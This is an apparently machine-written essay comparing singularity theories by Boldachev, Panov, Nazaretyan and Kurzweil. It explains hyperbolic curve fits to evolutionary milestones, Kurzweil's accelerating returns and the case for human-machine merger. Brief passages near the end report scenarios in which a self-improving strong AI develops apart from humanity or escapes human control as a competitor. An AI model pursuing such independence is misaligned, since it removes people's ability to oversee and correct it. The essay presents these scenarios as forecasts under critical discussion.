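# Alexander Boldachev on the singularity, compared with Panov, Nazaretyan and Kurzweil

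## Boldachev's account of the singularity

The singularity is a proposed turning point, usually placed in the twenty-first century, after which human history would stop following its present pattern. Authors disagree about what would change. Some start from the long history of life and society, in which major changes seem to come at shorter and shorter intervals, while others start from computers and expect machines that outthink people.

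Alexander Boldachev writes in Russian on the philosophy of evolution. Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, calculated that evolutionary turning points come ever faster and converge on a date. Akop Nazaretyan, who worked at the Institute of Oriental Studies of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow, interpreted that convergence as a coming crisis for civilisation. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and Google engineer, expects humans to merge with their machines. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, credits Kurzweil more than anyone else with making the subject popular. Boldachev's position is the least documented of the four, and this comparison does not establish what he takes the singularity to be.

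### Two meanings of the word

The older meaning comes from mathematics, where a function has a singularity at a point where its value goes to infinity, as 1/x does at zero. Curves fitted to historical data sometimes have such a point. The Russian article *Глобальное общество как точка сингулярности* ("Global society as a point of singularity") describes how the acceleration of certain modern trends, when extrapolated, follows a hyperbola, with a point in time at which the speed of change must become infinite. Since nothing real changes infinitely fast, the article concludes that something must happen at that moment, either to society or to the processes in question. The Russian version of Korotayev's article, *Сингулярность XXI века в контексте Большой истории*, uses the term "mathematical singularity" for this.

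A technological singularity is the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee. Even this meaning covers several ideas. LessWrong's *Singularity*, a reference page of an online forum on reasoning and AI, follows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in sorting them into three schools:

- Kurzweil's school, "accelerating change", projects the exponential growth of information technology forward and arrives at 2045.
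- The "event horizon" school follows the writer Vernor Vinge, who reasoned that predicting an agent takes at least as much intelligence as the agent has. Once something smarter than humans exists, people can no longer foresee what technology will do.
- The "intelligence explosion", an idea of the mathematician I. J. Good, is a feedback loop in which an intelligence improves itself and so becomes better at improving itself. The loop need not run on computers alone, since people with augmented or genetically altered brains could also start it.

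None of the three requires anything to become infinite. Vinge's argument does not depend on a curve. If it holds at all, it would hold whenever the first superhuman mind appeared. It is probably too strong as stated, since a weak chess player who cannot predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict who will win. Fitting a hyperbola to the history of life, meanwhile, requires no assumption about computers. Either kind of singularity could occur without the other.

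Writers nevertheless conflate the two. *Глобальное общество как точка сингулярности* lists Kurzweil's technological singularity beside demographic and evolutionary ones, as though all were cases of the same hyperbola. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev are more careful in *Мир стоит на пороге эпохи технологической сингулярности* (2025) ("The world stands on the threshold of the era of technological singularity"). They compare a forecast of human-level AI by 2027–2029 with the date of what they call the "evolutionary singularity", and so treat any match between the two dates as something to explain.

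### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

An exponential curve has no singularity, so "exponential" has to be used precisely on this subject. Popular accounts often use it for any growth that looks explosive.

If a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its size, then dx/dt = kx and x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is constant, about 0.69/k. The quantity remains finite at every future date, and no date on the curve is qualitatively different from any other.

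If the growth rate is proportional to the square of the size, dx/dt = kx², the solution is the hyperbola x = 1/(k(T − t)), where T = 1/(kx₀) and x₀ is the size at t = 0. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the finite time before T. The formula gives infinity at T and negative numbers after it, but a population or a rate of invention can't be negative.

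The table compares two quantities that start at 1 and at first grow by 1 per cent a year. For the hyperbola, this puts T at year 100.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.72 | infinite |

The exponential and the hyperbola are practically indistinguishable for the first decade, and with noisy data they could stay so for much longer. Given a long enough record, plotting the data against time is a simple way to tell them apart. An exponential gives a straight line when its logarithm is plotted, and a hyperbola gives one when 1/x is plotted. The hyperbola's line reaches zero at date T.

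Both curves belong to one family, dx/dt = kxᵖ. Growth is exponential if p is 1, slower than exponential if p is below 1, and reaches infinity at a finite date if p is above 1. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. This applies to the intelligence explosion too, because an AI's ability to improve itself does not settle whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for self-improving agents quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human rests on growth assumptions without enough support, and that the best-known philosophical defences, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, do not supply it.

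Kurzweil's argument is about exponential growth, but Korotayev finds that Kurzweil's own list of historical events lies along a hyperbola.

### From an infinite value to a turning point

The argument from a mathematical singularity to a turning point in history starts by measuring how fast a quantity, or a series of major events, changes. A hyperbola fits the record and becomes infinite at time T. Infinite values are impossible in the physical world, so the law behind the curve must fail, and T is then taken to be a turning point in history.

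The last step is the weak one. Since infinite values are impossible, the law must fail at T or earlier, but the failure doesn't have to be dramatic. A curve can follow a hyperbola for centuries and then gradually depart from it.

World population is the best test, because its predicted date passed last month. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They had fitted a hyperbola almost perfectly to about two thousand years of population estimates. Their formula was roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The formula later failed. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2 per cent a year, and has since fallen below 1 per cent. For 2020 the formula gives over 26 billion people, but there were about 7.8 billion. On 13 November 2026 about 8.3 billion people were alive, and the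 population had stopped following the hyperbola about half a century earlier.

A defender of the method can reasonably reply that population did change course. The fall in birth rates across most of the world is a major historical event, and anyone who had said in 1960 that the old pattern could not last much longer would have been right. The physicist Sergei Kapitsa accounted for this change in his equation. On a simple hyperbola, population grows each year by C/(T − t)², which becomes infinite at T. Kapitsa added a constant to the denominator, making it C/((T − t)² + τ²), where τ is comparable to a human generation or two. Yearly growth then peaks at T and declines, and the total levels off, so T marks the middle of a transition.

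A good hyperbolic fit is some evidence that a trend cannot continue, weaker evidence about when it will stop, and no evidence about what comes next. Collapse, a plateau and a passage to some new form of organisation are all compatible with the same data, so an author who prefers one of them needs a separate argument for it. A fit to a list of "major events" is weaker evidence than a fit to population counts, because someone has to decide which events are major. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, puts weight on the fact that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently arrived at a date near the middle of this century. The strength of that evidence depends on how independent their lists were.

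### What is known of Boldachev's position

Two Russian books are most likely to contain Boldachev's argument. *Новации. Суждения в русле эволюционной парадигмы* ("Innovations: Judgements in Line with the Evolutionary Paradigm") dates from about 2007. *Финита ля история* (roughly "History Is Over") dates from about 2008 and is apparently about a political, cultural and economic singularity. The titles and dates are unconfirmed.

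The one confirmed text, Boldachev's *Subject-Event Ontology Without Global Time* (2025), describes a formal way for computer systems to record events without a shared clock, ordering them by explicit references from one event to another. Boldachev demonstrates the scheme on a workflow engine called boldsea. This is a different subject from the singularity, and the scheme implies no view about the future of humanity.

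That leaves the main questions about the account unanswered: what Boldachev thinks reaches its limit at the singularity, what drives evolution towards it, when it should come and what becomes of humanity afterwards. It is also unknown whether AI has any part in it and whether Boldachev's view has changed since the first book.

The phrase "political, cultural and economic singularity" is ambiguous, even if it describes the 2008 book correctly. It could refer to a curve fitted to social data, in which case everything above about hyperbolas would apply, including the weak last step. It could mean that existing institutions have used up their possibilities, a claim that doesn't depend on a curve and would have to be tested against the history of those institutions. Or "singularity" could be a metaphor for a very large change. The most useful clue would be how Boldachev arrived at any date he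 gives, whether from a formula, a forecast about machines, or a judgement about the state of society.

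## Panov and Nazaretyan on accelerating evolution

Panov dates the singularity using a formula fitted to a list of events. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005), he treats the history of life and humanity as one process with a series of phase transitions, in which life or society passes to a new form of organisation.

The list has nineteen entries, numbered 0 to 18. It begins with the origin of life about 4 billion years ago. The second entry is the oxygen crisis, when cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen and poisoned most existing microbes, and the third is the Cambrian explosion, when the main groups of animals appeared. Reptiles, mammals, apes and the first hominids follow. Five entries cover the Stone Age before farming, and the last seven run from farming and the first cities to steam power and the information revolution of 1950.

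Each interval on the list is shorter than the one before. The first lasted 2.5 billion years and the last 120 years. The average ratio between neighbouring intervals is about 2.7, although individual ratios range from about 1.1 to about 7.

### The formula

Panov describes the shrinking intervals with a geometric progression:

t(n) = t* − T/α^n

- n is the number of the transition and t(n) is its date.
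- T is the length of the whole period, from the origin of life to the limit.
- α is the factor by which each phase is shorter than the one before.
- t* is the limit date, which Panov calls the singularity of evolution.

T/α^n is the time left before the limit t*. It shrinks with every transition but never reaches zero, so the formula allows infinitely many transitions before t*. Russian writers call this converging series Panov's vertical, because a graph of how often transitions occur becomes vertical at t*. Taking logarithms gives lg(t* − t(n)) = lg T − n lg α, which is a straight line in n. Panov fitted that line and got α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years.

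With T = 4 billion years and α = 2.67, α¹⁰ is about 18,400, so 217,000 years are left at the tenth transition. At the eighteenth, α¹⁸ is about 47.6 million and 84 years are left. The table lists such values beside Panov's own dates, counted back from 2004.

| n | Transition | Years before 2004, Panov's list | Years left, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Origin of life | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| 2 | Cambrian explosion | 570 million | 561 million |
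| 4 | Rise of mammals | 66 million | 79 million |
| 6 | First hominids | 4–5 million | 11 million |
| 8 | Fire, *Homo erectus* | 700,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10 | Neanderthal culture | 100,000–150,000 | 217,000 |
| 12 | Farming | 9,000–12,000 | 30,000 |
| 14 | Empires, new philosophies | 2,750 | 4,300 |
| 16 | Printing, manufacture | 500 | 600 |
| 18 | Information revolution | 54 | 84 |

The formula is off by a factor of two or more in the middle of the list. T is also a fitted parameter, and a value somewhat below 4 billion years would reduce the errors but not remove them. The errors are hard to see on Panov's graph because its logarithmic scale covers about eight orders of magnitude.

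Panov concedes that no exact method exists for choosing the events, and he allows each date to move by up to 30 per cent. He presents the formula as a description of the past that can't support serious predictions of the far future. He cites the Australian economist Graeme Snooks for a mechanism. Snooks argues that the outputs of one stage of evolution become the inputs of the next.

The whole error range for t*, 1989 to 2019, has passed. Transitions did not start occurring every year and then every day, so the progression has broken off, as it had to. Whether the break means anything is still disputed.

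### Korotayev's re-analysis

Korotayev fitted a curve to the rate of transitions. The rate at each event is one divided by the number of years until the next event, so a gap of a century gives a rate of 0.01 a year. He used Panov's earlier Russian list, which adds the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, and a list by the physicist Theodore Modis that Kurzweil had borrowed for *The Singularity Is Near*. Both sets of rates lie along a hyperbola.

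| | Panov's list | Modis–Kurzweil list |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 20 | 27 |
| First event | Origin of life | Origin of the Milky Way |
| Fitted rate | 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01 | 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003 |
| R² | 0.9991 | 0.9989 |
| Limit date | 2027 | 2029 |

R² is the share of the variation the curve accounts for, so both fits are nearly perfect. With the constant rounded to 2, the equations give a rate of about one major transition per century at 200 years before the limit, and about one per thousand years at 2,000 years before it.

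Such a close fit is easier to get than it looks. Suppose each event lies k times closer to the limit than the one before. The gap to the next event is then (1 − 1/k) of the time remaining. The rate is one divided by that gap, so the rate multiplied by the time remaining is k/(k − 1). That product is 2 when k is 2, 1.5 when k is 3 and about 1.1 when k is 10. Because it varies so little, the points will lie close to a hyperbola with an exponent near 1 even if the spacing is very uneven. The remaining scatter is barely visible on a logarithmic scale covering billions of years.

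The limit date is also less certain than one might infer from R². Moving it by thirty years makes no visible difference to how well the Cambrian explosion fits the curve, so almost all the information about the date comes from the last few entries in the list. Panov got 2004 and Korotayev got 2027 from nearly the same list by different methods, and Korotayev's date lies outside Panov's error range.

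### Who chooses the events?

People know the recent past in finer detail than the distant past. Someone writing in 2000 would count steam power and computing as separate revolutions, but might count two equally important changes in the chemistry of early cells as one, or miss them because they left no trace. The intervals between listed revolutions could therefore shrink even if evolution did not accelerate.

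Korotayev shared some of these doubts. He had many complaints about the selection, description and dating of the events, and took the calculations seriously only after the two lists gave almost the same equation. He confirmed with both compilers that neither had known of the other's work. Modis worked in Geneva from Western sources, while Panov worked in Moscow from mostly Russian ones, and their bibliographies had no item in common. The lists match poorly between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis has ten events and Panov seven.

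Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, tests a version of the objection based on the Weber–Fechner law, under which the perceived strength of a stimulus grows with the logarithm of its physical strength. Applied to history, the law would make people quicker to rate a recent event as major than a remote one. Korotayev accepts that this can produce a hyperbolic series but attributes the pattern in the two lists mainly to real acceleration.

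Different bibliographies rule out copying but not a shared bias, because two people compiling lists within a year or so of each other have the same recent past. A bias towards recent events should put the limit close to the compiler's own time, and Panov, publishing in 2005, got 2004. Lists from other periods would be a better test. Korotayev mentions that in 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated a limit for human history and got 1921 by one version of the calculation and 2025 by another. The first date looks like a result of this bias, and the second is close to Korotayev's own date.

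A different choice of events can remove the acceleration. In *Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition to the New Phase of Social Evolution*, Dobrolyubov lists transformations in the structure of societies and fits them with T(n) = −11214 + 1893n. The formula places them 1,893 years apart, with the eighth, the arrival of a global society, in AD 3930. A linear formula doesn't reach infinity at any finite date, so "singularity" here means a final change of structure. Dobrolyubov also objects that exact mathematics applied to loosely defined events can't yield an exactly defined singularity.

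Population growth gives the human part of the acceleration some support from outside the lists of events. Korotayev reports calculations by Alexey Fomin in which world population grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 between one transition and the next, close to Panov's α of 2.67. If population grows hyperbolically, it is inversely proportional to the time remaining before the singularity, so each 2.67-fold increase in population cuts that time by the same factor. The acceleration in population growth and in the transitions could then be one process, in which more people make more inventions and those inventions make it possible to feed more people. However, Fomin's calculations still depend on Panov's choice of events, and human population can't explain the spacing of events before humans existed, such as the appearance of the dinosaurs and the first mammals.

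This link is also why Korotayev expects no explosion. He infers that the wider process began to slow when population growth did, about half a century ago. The limit date would then mark an inflection point, where acceleration gives way to a long deceleration. Panov later studied a slowdown in scientific and technological growth. Malkov (2020), in *About the Singularity in Biological and Social Evolution*, goes further and treats hyperbolic growth as a recurring phase, which would make the present singularity one of many. In this account, an innovation opens a new ecological niche, growth feeds on itself until something inhibits it, and a slower period follows until the next innovation.

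### Nazaretyan's branching futures

Nazaretyan thinks it is unique. He places Panov's series within mega-history, a single history of the universe, life and society. In this account, cosmic evolution slowed for billions of years after the Big Bang and began to speed up perhaps 10 billion years ago, once exploding stars had scattered the heavy elements that complex chemistry needs. Nazaretyan expects the series to end around the mid-twenty-first century, in a transition comparable to the origin of life.

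Nazaretyan's mid-century date is weakly supported. He bases it on agreement among Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil. Korotayev objects that the three did not agree in the way Nazaretyan supposes, because Snooks calculated no singularity, Kurzweil never formally fitted the curve, and Panov's own figure was 2004.

His account of earlier transitions also relies heavily on the curve. Nazaretyan (2013), in *Середина XXI века: загадка сингулярности* ("The middle of the 21st century: the riddle of the singularity"), argues that meteorites and volcanoes cannot explain the great turning points, since the crises came as if on schedule. He looks for the causes within the systems themselves, whose activity changes their surroundings until the mechanisms that had kept them stable start to do harm. This is a plausible account of a society that exhausts its soil. For the extinction of the dinosaurs, however, there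 is physical evidence of an asteroid impact, including a crater of the right age, and a loose fit to nineteen chosen events is not enough to outweigh it.

At each turning point, Nazaretyan holds, several futures were possible. He calls this a polyfurcation, meaning a branching into more than two paths, and sorts the paths by their "attractors", the states towards which a system tends to move:

- The *simple attractor* is breakdown. Civilisation decays, then the biosphere, and the Earth ends up as lifeless as the Moon. War with cheap new weapons, ecological collapse and the biological degeneration of humanity could all lead there.
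- The *horizontal strange attractor* is a halt at the present level of complexity. Nazaretyan compares it to the promised communist future and expects it to give way to decline sooner or later.
- The *vertical strange attractor* is a passage to greater complexity, with intelligence, probably no longer purely human, acting on a cosmic scale.

Life on Earth has taken the third path every time so far. This is poor evidence that it will do so again, because observers could exist only on a planet with that history. Nazaretyan accepts this point and supposes that most inhabited planets failed to take that path at some earlier transition.

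### The techno-humanitarian balance

Which path humanity takes depends, for Nazaretyan, on a relation he calls the techno-humanitarian balance: the more powerful a society's technology, the better its cultural restraints must be if it is to survive. He writes it as

S = f₁(R)/f₂(T)

where S is the society's internal stability, R the quality of its cultural restraints and T its technological power. (This T has nothing to do with the period T in Panov's formula.) Stability against outside shocks, such as droughts and invasions, increases with technology alone. A technologically strong society is thus safer from nature and more exposed to its own leaders and moods.

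The psychology behind the equation begins when a new technology outgrows the old restraints and early successes make people feel that everything is allowed. They then want more successes and look for small, easily won wars. Strong emotion also simplifies their picture of the world, so restraint weakens just when it should be growing. Societies that fail to correct this destroy their environment or themselves, and those with better restraints remain. Nazaretyan traces the process back to *Homo habilis*, whose instincts were too weak to restrain the killing that stone choppers made easy, and suggests that an irrational fear of the dead was among the first artificial restraints.

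Nazaretyan's main evidence is the Bloodshed Ratio, the number of killings in a period, from war, political repression and everyday violence, divided by the size of the population. His group found that the ratio fell unevenly over thousands of years while weapons improved and people lived closer together. From 2000 to 2010 about 500,000 people a year died violently in a world of nearly 7 billion, or about 7 per 100,000, which Nazaretyan regards as a record low.

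The hypothesis predicts a falling ratio, but the ratio would also fall if strong states suppressed feuds or if trade made neighbours worth more alive. The estimates for early periods come from scattered skeletons and chronicles. A harder problem is that R has no independent measure. If a society's survival is the proof that its restraints were good enough, no test can refute the balance. Testing it would require scoring the restraints of many societies without knowing their fates, then checking whether those with low scores collapsed more often at a given level of technology.

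Even if the balance did govern the past, it wouldn't guarantee that civilisation will survive. Around the turn of the century Nazaretyan agreed with the British astronomer Martin Rees that civilisation had a 50 per cent chance of surviving to 2100. By 2017 he thought this too optimistic, because he saw the mood turning towards war since 2011 and knowledge of how to make dangerous weapons spreading beyond the control of governments. The decisive change he asks for is a sense of purpose that needs no enemy. Religions, nations and classes have always held together partly by opposing outsiders, and he isn't sure that the human brain is capable of such a purpose.

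Nazaretyan suggests that a symbiosis of biological and artificial minds could remove the brain's periodic need for fear and anger. He expects the history of "biological" humanity to end this century, one way or another, but dismisses war between humans and cyborgs as a subject for films. He argues that intelligence and morality developed together, and that a mind that moves to a new physical medium will still remember the disasters that taught it restraint. This might hold for a mind that grows out of human culture and keeps its values, but it would not hold for one that learned about human disasters without acquiring any motive to avoid them.

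### Strong AI and the limit date

Panov long left AI out of the calculation. In *Перспективы искусственного интеллекта и теорема Пенроуза* ("Prospects for artificial intelligence and Penrose's theorem"), a talk he first gave around 2012 and gave again in October 2018, Panov (2018) warned against confusing the technological singularity with the evolutionary one, which he put somewhere between 2000 and 2050. He defined strong AI as a machine that surpasses the collective intelligence of humanity at its best, and he saw no sign that anyone could create one in the foreseeable future.

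His first reason was that computing power is not enough if no one knows what to program. In 1975 the astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky had predicted machines superior to the human mind within decades. Computers had since become about ten billion times faster, but no such machine existed. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, all mapped, but attempts since the mid-1990s to simulate its nervous system had reproduced little more than its body movements.

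Panov also thought that Kurzweil might have underestimated the brain's computing power. Counting signals between neurons gives about 10¹⁶ operations a second (10¹¹ neurons, 10³ synapses each, 100 signals a second). If the microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside each cell, also compute, the figure rises to 10²⁶. Panov's last reason was the physicist Roger Penrose's argument, which Panov called a theorem, that ordinary computers cannot produce strong AI even in principle.

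The forecast has held up poorly. In his slides, Panov says that machine translation has barely improved since the early 1990s, which was already out of date in 2018, and asks where the intelligent robot secretaries are. He also lists deep learning among techniques that might be insufficient in principle. Deep learning has since produced systems that translate fluently, hold conversations, write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, and none of this required simulating a worm or a microtubule first. No machine yet surpasses all of humanity in everything, so Panov's strict definition remains unmet, and Penrose's claim about what is possible in principle is still a philosophical question. But in 2026 it is no longer reasonable to say there is no sign of strong AI.

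Panov later connected the two singularities. In notes from 2020, summarised by Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) in the *Herald of the Russian Academy of Sciences*, he reasons that a strong AI able to improve itself would develop separately and leave humanity to degrade. If strong AI proves impossible, he thinks machines will have to exist in symbiosis with human minds, and the two could form a system at a new evolutionary level.

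Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev take the connection much further. They put the probability of human-level AI in 2027–2029 close to one, because the forecasts of AI company leaders and others coincide with Korotayev's limit dates of 2027 and 2029. They expect a "bifurcation time" of 15 to 20 years to follow, in which humanity can still choose its path. If people keep control, humans and AI advance together with humans in the lead, but if AI becomes a competitor that takes over intellectual work, humanity degrades. They doubt that superintelligence could follow within months of human-level AI, since a machine that reproduces itself would need fully automated factories for chips and sensors, which they don't expect before the mid-2030s. They also don't expect technology as a whole to accelerate as Kurzweil predicts.

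Human-level AI may well arrive by 2029, but the coincidence of dates adds very little to the case for it. The hyperbola describes how often someone's chosen milestones occurred and contains no information about software. The AI forecasts rest on recent progress in the field and would be no stronger or weaker without Panov's list. The match is also less surprising than the article suggests, because both kinds of date tend to fall close to the time of writing. The argument is also in tension with itself, because if global evolution has been slowing since the 1970s or 1980s, as the article maintains, the turning point came decades ago, and the curve does not require a second one in 2027.

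## Kurzweil on accelerating returns and merger with machines

Panov's doubts about strong AI were partly a reply to Kurzweil, who expects human-level machines by 2029. Kurzweil bases this forecast on the falling price of computing and on a theory of why the price should keep falling. He also once published a list of turning points that happens to follow a hyperbola, but his forecast doesn't depend on that list.

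### How each stage builds the next

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argues that in both biological and technological evolution, the most capable products of one stage are used to create the next. Body plans that appeared in the Cambrian explosion allowed organs such as the brain to evolve faster, and engineers now use computers to design better computers. Since better tools shorten the work of making still better ones, the rate of progress grows exponentially. Kurzweil estimates that it doubles about every ten years. If that doubling time stayed constant, the twenty-first century would contain about 14,800 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Kurzweil's figure is 20,000 because he thinks the doubling time is shrinking.

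No single technology grows like this for long. Each follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a levelling off as the method reaches its limits. Growth continues only if engineers find a new method. Kurzweil counts five methods in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

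His main evidence is the speed of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, measured in calculations per second for $1,000. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, then two years until 1966, and about one year by 2001. He fitted this formula to the data:

C = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The table gives some of its values, with the doubling time that the formula implies at each date.

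| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.7 years |

Kurzweil puts the human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a level his curve reaches around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card launched in 2025 at about $2,000, does roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at its lowest precision. The lowest precision is the fair comparison because Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onwards count only the simple calculations that neural networks use. Per $1,000, the card delivers about a sixtieth of what the curve gives for 2025, which puts the hardware five or six years behind.

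### Why 2045?

The essay also derives the growth from a simple model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, so dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds spending on computers, which grows exponentially on its own schedule:

dW/dt = k·e^(at)·W, so W = W₀·exp((k/a)(e^(at) − 1))

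The result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The solution printed in the essay has an exponent that grows only with t², which is a slip in the algebra, but the formula fitted to the data is a true double exponential.)

Even a double exponential is finite at every date. Growth would be hyperbolic only if spending rose in proportion to W, which would give dW/dt = kW². Kurzweil doesn't assume this, and he says that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". His singularity looks like a break only to people whose intelligence has stayed the same.

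So Kurzweil expects a certain level of capability by 2045, but the level he gives has varied. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on his forecasts, quotes him as expecting people to multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by then. *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (MIT News, 2025) reports that he said a millionfold in an October 2025 lecture. If capability doubles every year, those two levels are ten years apart, so 2045 is best read as a rough guess about when the change will be enormous.

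### The case for merger

Kurzweil argues that people can become superhuman minds by merging with machines, and that those who remain purely biological will fall behind because brains don't get faster. He estimates that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, and that even genetic engineering would barely change that. Machines improve every year and can copy what they learn. Someone who has learned French can't copy that knowledge to a friend, but a skill learned by one computer can be copied to a million others the same day. Kurzweil expects superhuman minds to treat purely biological people kindly, as servants would, while spending only a trivial part of their thought on them.

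Kurzweil proposes joining brains to machines with nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller, which a person would swallow or have injected. Billions of them would settle in the brain's capillaries, detect and trigger the firing of nearby neurons, and communicate by radio. They could add connections between distant neurons or link the brain to artificial neurons outside it. Kurzweil prefers nanobots to surgical implants because they could spread throughout the brain instead of reaching only a few places, and could leave on command. In 2001 he expected the technology by about 2030.

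Kurzweil's current forecast comes from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The book, as quoted in a Publishers Weekly review, forecasts that interfaces designed with the help of superhuman AI will extend the neocortex with "layers of virtual neurons" in the cloud. Kurzweil said in 2024 that nanobots will make the connection in the 2030s, according to NAB Amplify, a media-industry site.

Kurzweil argues that a person who merged with machines would still be the same person, because people already survive a complete change of material. The body constantly replaces its atoms, but its pattern persists, like the shape of water flowing around rocks. If surgeons replaced a few neurons with artificial ones that worked identically, the patient would keep the same memories and sense of humour, and friends would notice nothing. If the surgeons repeated this until no biological neurons remained,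 there would be no step at which one person ended and another began.

Kurzweil himself gives the best counter-argument. Suppose someone scans his brain while he sleeps and builds a copy. The copy shares his pattern, but he is still in bed, so the copy can't be him, and destroying the original would kill him. Gradual replacement ends in the same state as copying followed by destruction, so perhaps it kills him too, without anyone noticing. He answers that ordinary life also replaces a person bit by bit, but he takes the argument no further in the essay.

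The two procedures do differ in one respect. Gradual replacement never produces two people and never interrupts the brain's activity, so anyone who thinks survival depends on continuity can accept the replacement and refuse the copy. Adding artificial neurons to an intact brain is even easier to accept, at least at first. But after a millionfold expansion, the original brain would do about a millionth of the thinking. Whether the rest still served the person's aims would depend on how it was built, and a wireless connection to the brain would not guarantee that it did.

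### Objections and replies

The economist John Quiggin, in a 2005 review that he reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), points out that no exponential trend continues indefinitely. Kurzweil accepts this for each individual technology but not for the succession of technologies. He says that rabbits in a new country run out of grass, but innovation depends on better tools and new problems, both of which increase as it proceeds. He concedes that matter and energy set a final limit, but he doesn't expect it to constrain innovation this century.

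That answer works well for final limits but less well for dates. A new method may not be ready when the old one slows down, and four successful changes of method in computing are a small sample. Carbon nanotube circuits, which Kurzweil expected to help carry the trend forward after flat silicon, haven't replaced it. The Nautilus review of the 2024 book makes a similar complaint, that the history of technology is full of dead ends.

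Quiggin also observes that progress outside computing has been slow. In 2005 Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and he could think of nothing in recent biotechnology to compare with penicillin or the Pill. Kurzweil, by contrast, denied in January 2001 that the boom of the 1990s was a bubble and said that productivity was just entering its explosive phase. Technology shares were already falling, and from the mid-2000s American productivity growth slowed for more than a decade while computers went on improving. Falling computing prices evidently do not raise general welfare at anything like the same rate. AI that does its own research could change this, though a clinical trial would still take years.

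Kurzweil agreed that hardware alone isn't enough for intelligence. He preferred to get the missing software from the brain, which nanobots would scan from the inside. He also answered the microtubule argument that Panov later used. Computing power grows so fast, he argued, that if the brain were a billion times more complex than he supposed, the delay would be only about 24 years. Engineers have since trained neural networks on enormous quantities of text without needing to copy the brain. Kurzweil had mentioned a similar approach as a possibility but thought it less compelling.

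Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, a review of the 2024 book, argues that faster processing doesn't create meaning. In this view, things matter to a living body because it can be hurt and can die, while a machine handles symbols without interpreting them. Kurzweil had already answered in 2001 that no objective test can detect consciousness, and that people will in practice believe machines that behave convincingly enough. He was right to call this a political prediction rather than a philosophical argument, because it leaves open what someone hoping to survive as an uploaded mind most needs to know, which is whether such a mind would experience anything.

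Sarosiek's objection is much weaker as a claim about what machines can do. She writes that models such as Gemini and GPT lack commonsense reasoning, citing work from 2023 and 2024, but newer systems reason far better. Machines can find proofs, whether or not they understand them in the sense she has in mind.

Her practical objections are stronger. In a heading in the 2024 book, Kurzweil promises diligent people "longevity escape velocity" by around 2030, meaning that medicine would add at least a year of life expectancy every year. Sarosiek replies that ageing involves genes, environment and the body's own regulation, and that the gene-editing tool CRISPR still makes unintended changes. She also expects the rich to get cognitive enhancement first, and governments or companies to misuse access to people's thoughts. The obvious reply on inequality is that prices fall, as they did for speech-recognition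 software, which Kurzweil's essay says cost $5,000 in 1985 and $50 in 2000. But a low price wouldn't protect someone whose extra neurons run on a company's servers, because the company could read them, alter them or switch them off.

### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil said on the American radio programme Science Friday in 2024 that he had predicted in 1999 that a computer would be able to do anything a human can do by 2029. The forecast has held up well. The best systems of late 2026 write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. They are less reliable than a careful person, and robots are still far behind people at ordinary physical work. Because the prediction includes physical work such as plumbing, it would fail if computers still lacked even one human ability in 2029. For intellectual work alone, 2029 now looks reasonable, and computers may get there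 sooner.

Whether the singularity has already begun is a separate dispute. On 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, reply that a singularity requires machines that surpass human intelligence and improve themselves, and that today's models do neither. They argue that models don't improve themselves because their internal settings are fixed once training ends and people start each new round of training. They also argue that intelligence has no single scale on which a machine could pass humans, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

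Their first argument is right about a single model but too narrow to cover the industry. Kurzweil's feedback requires each generation to help build the next, not a machine to rewrite itself while running, and AI now does a good deal of the programming for its successors. People still direct that process, so the loop isn't closed. The point about ladders is a good reason not to treat intelligence as one number, but it doesn't affect a forecast that anyone can check task by task.

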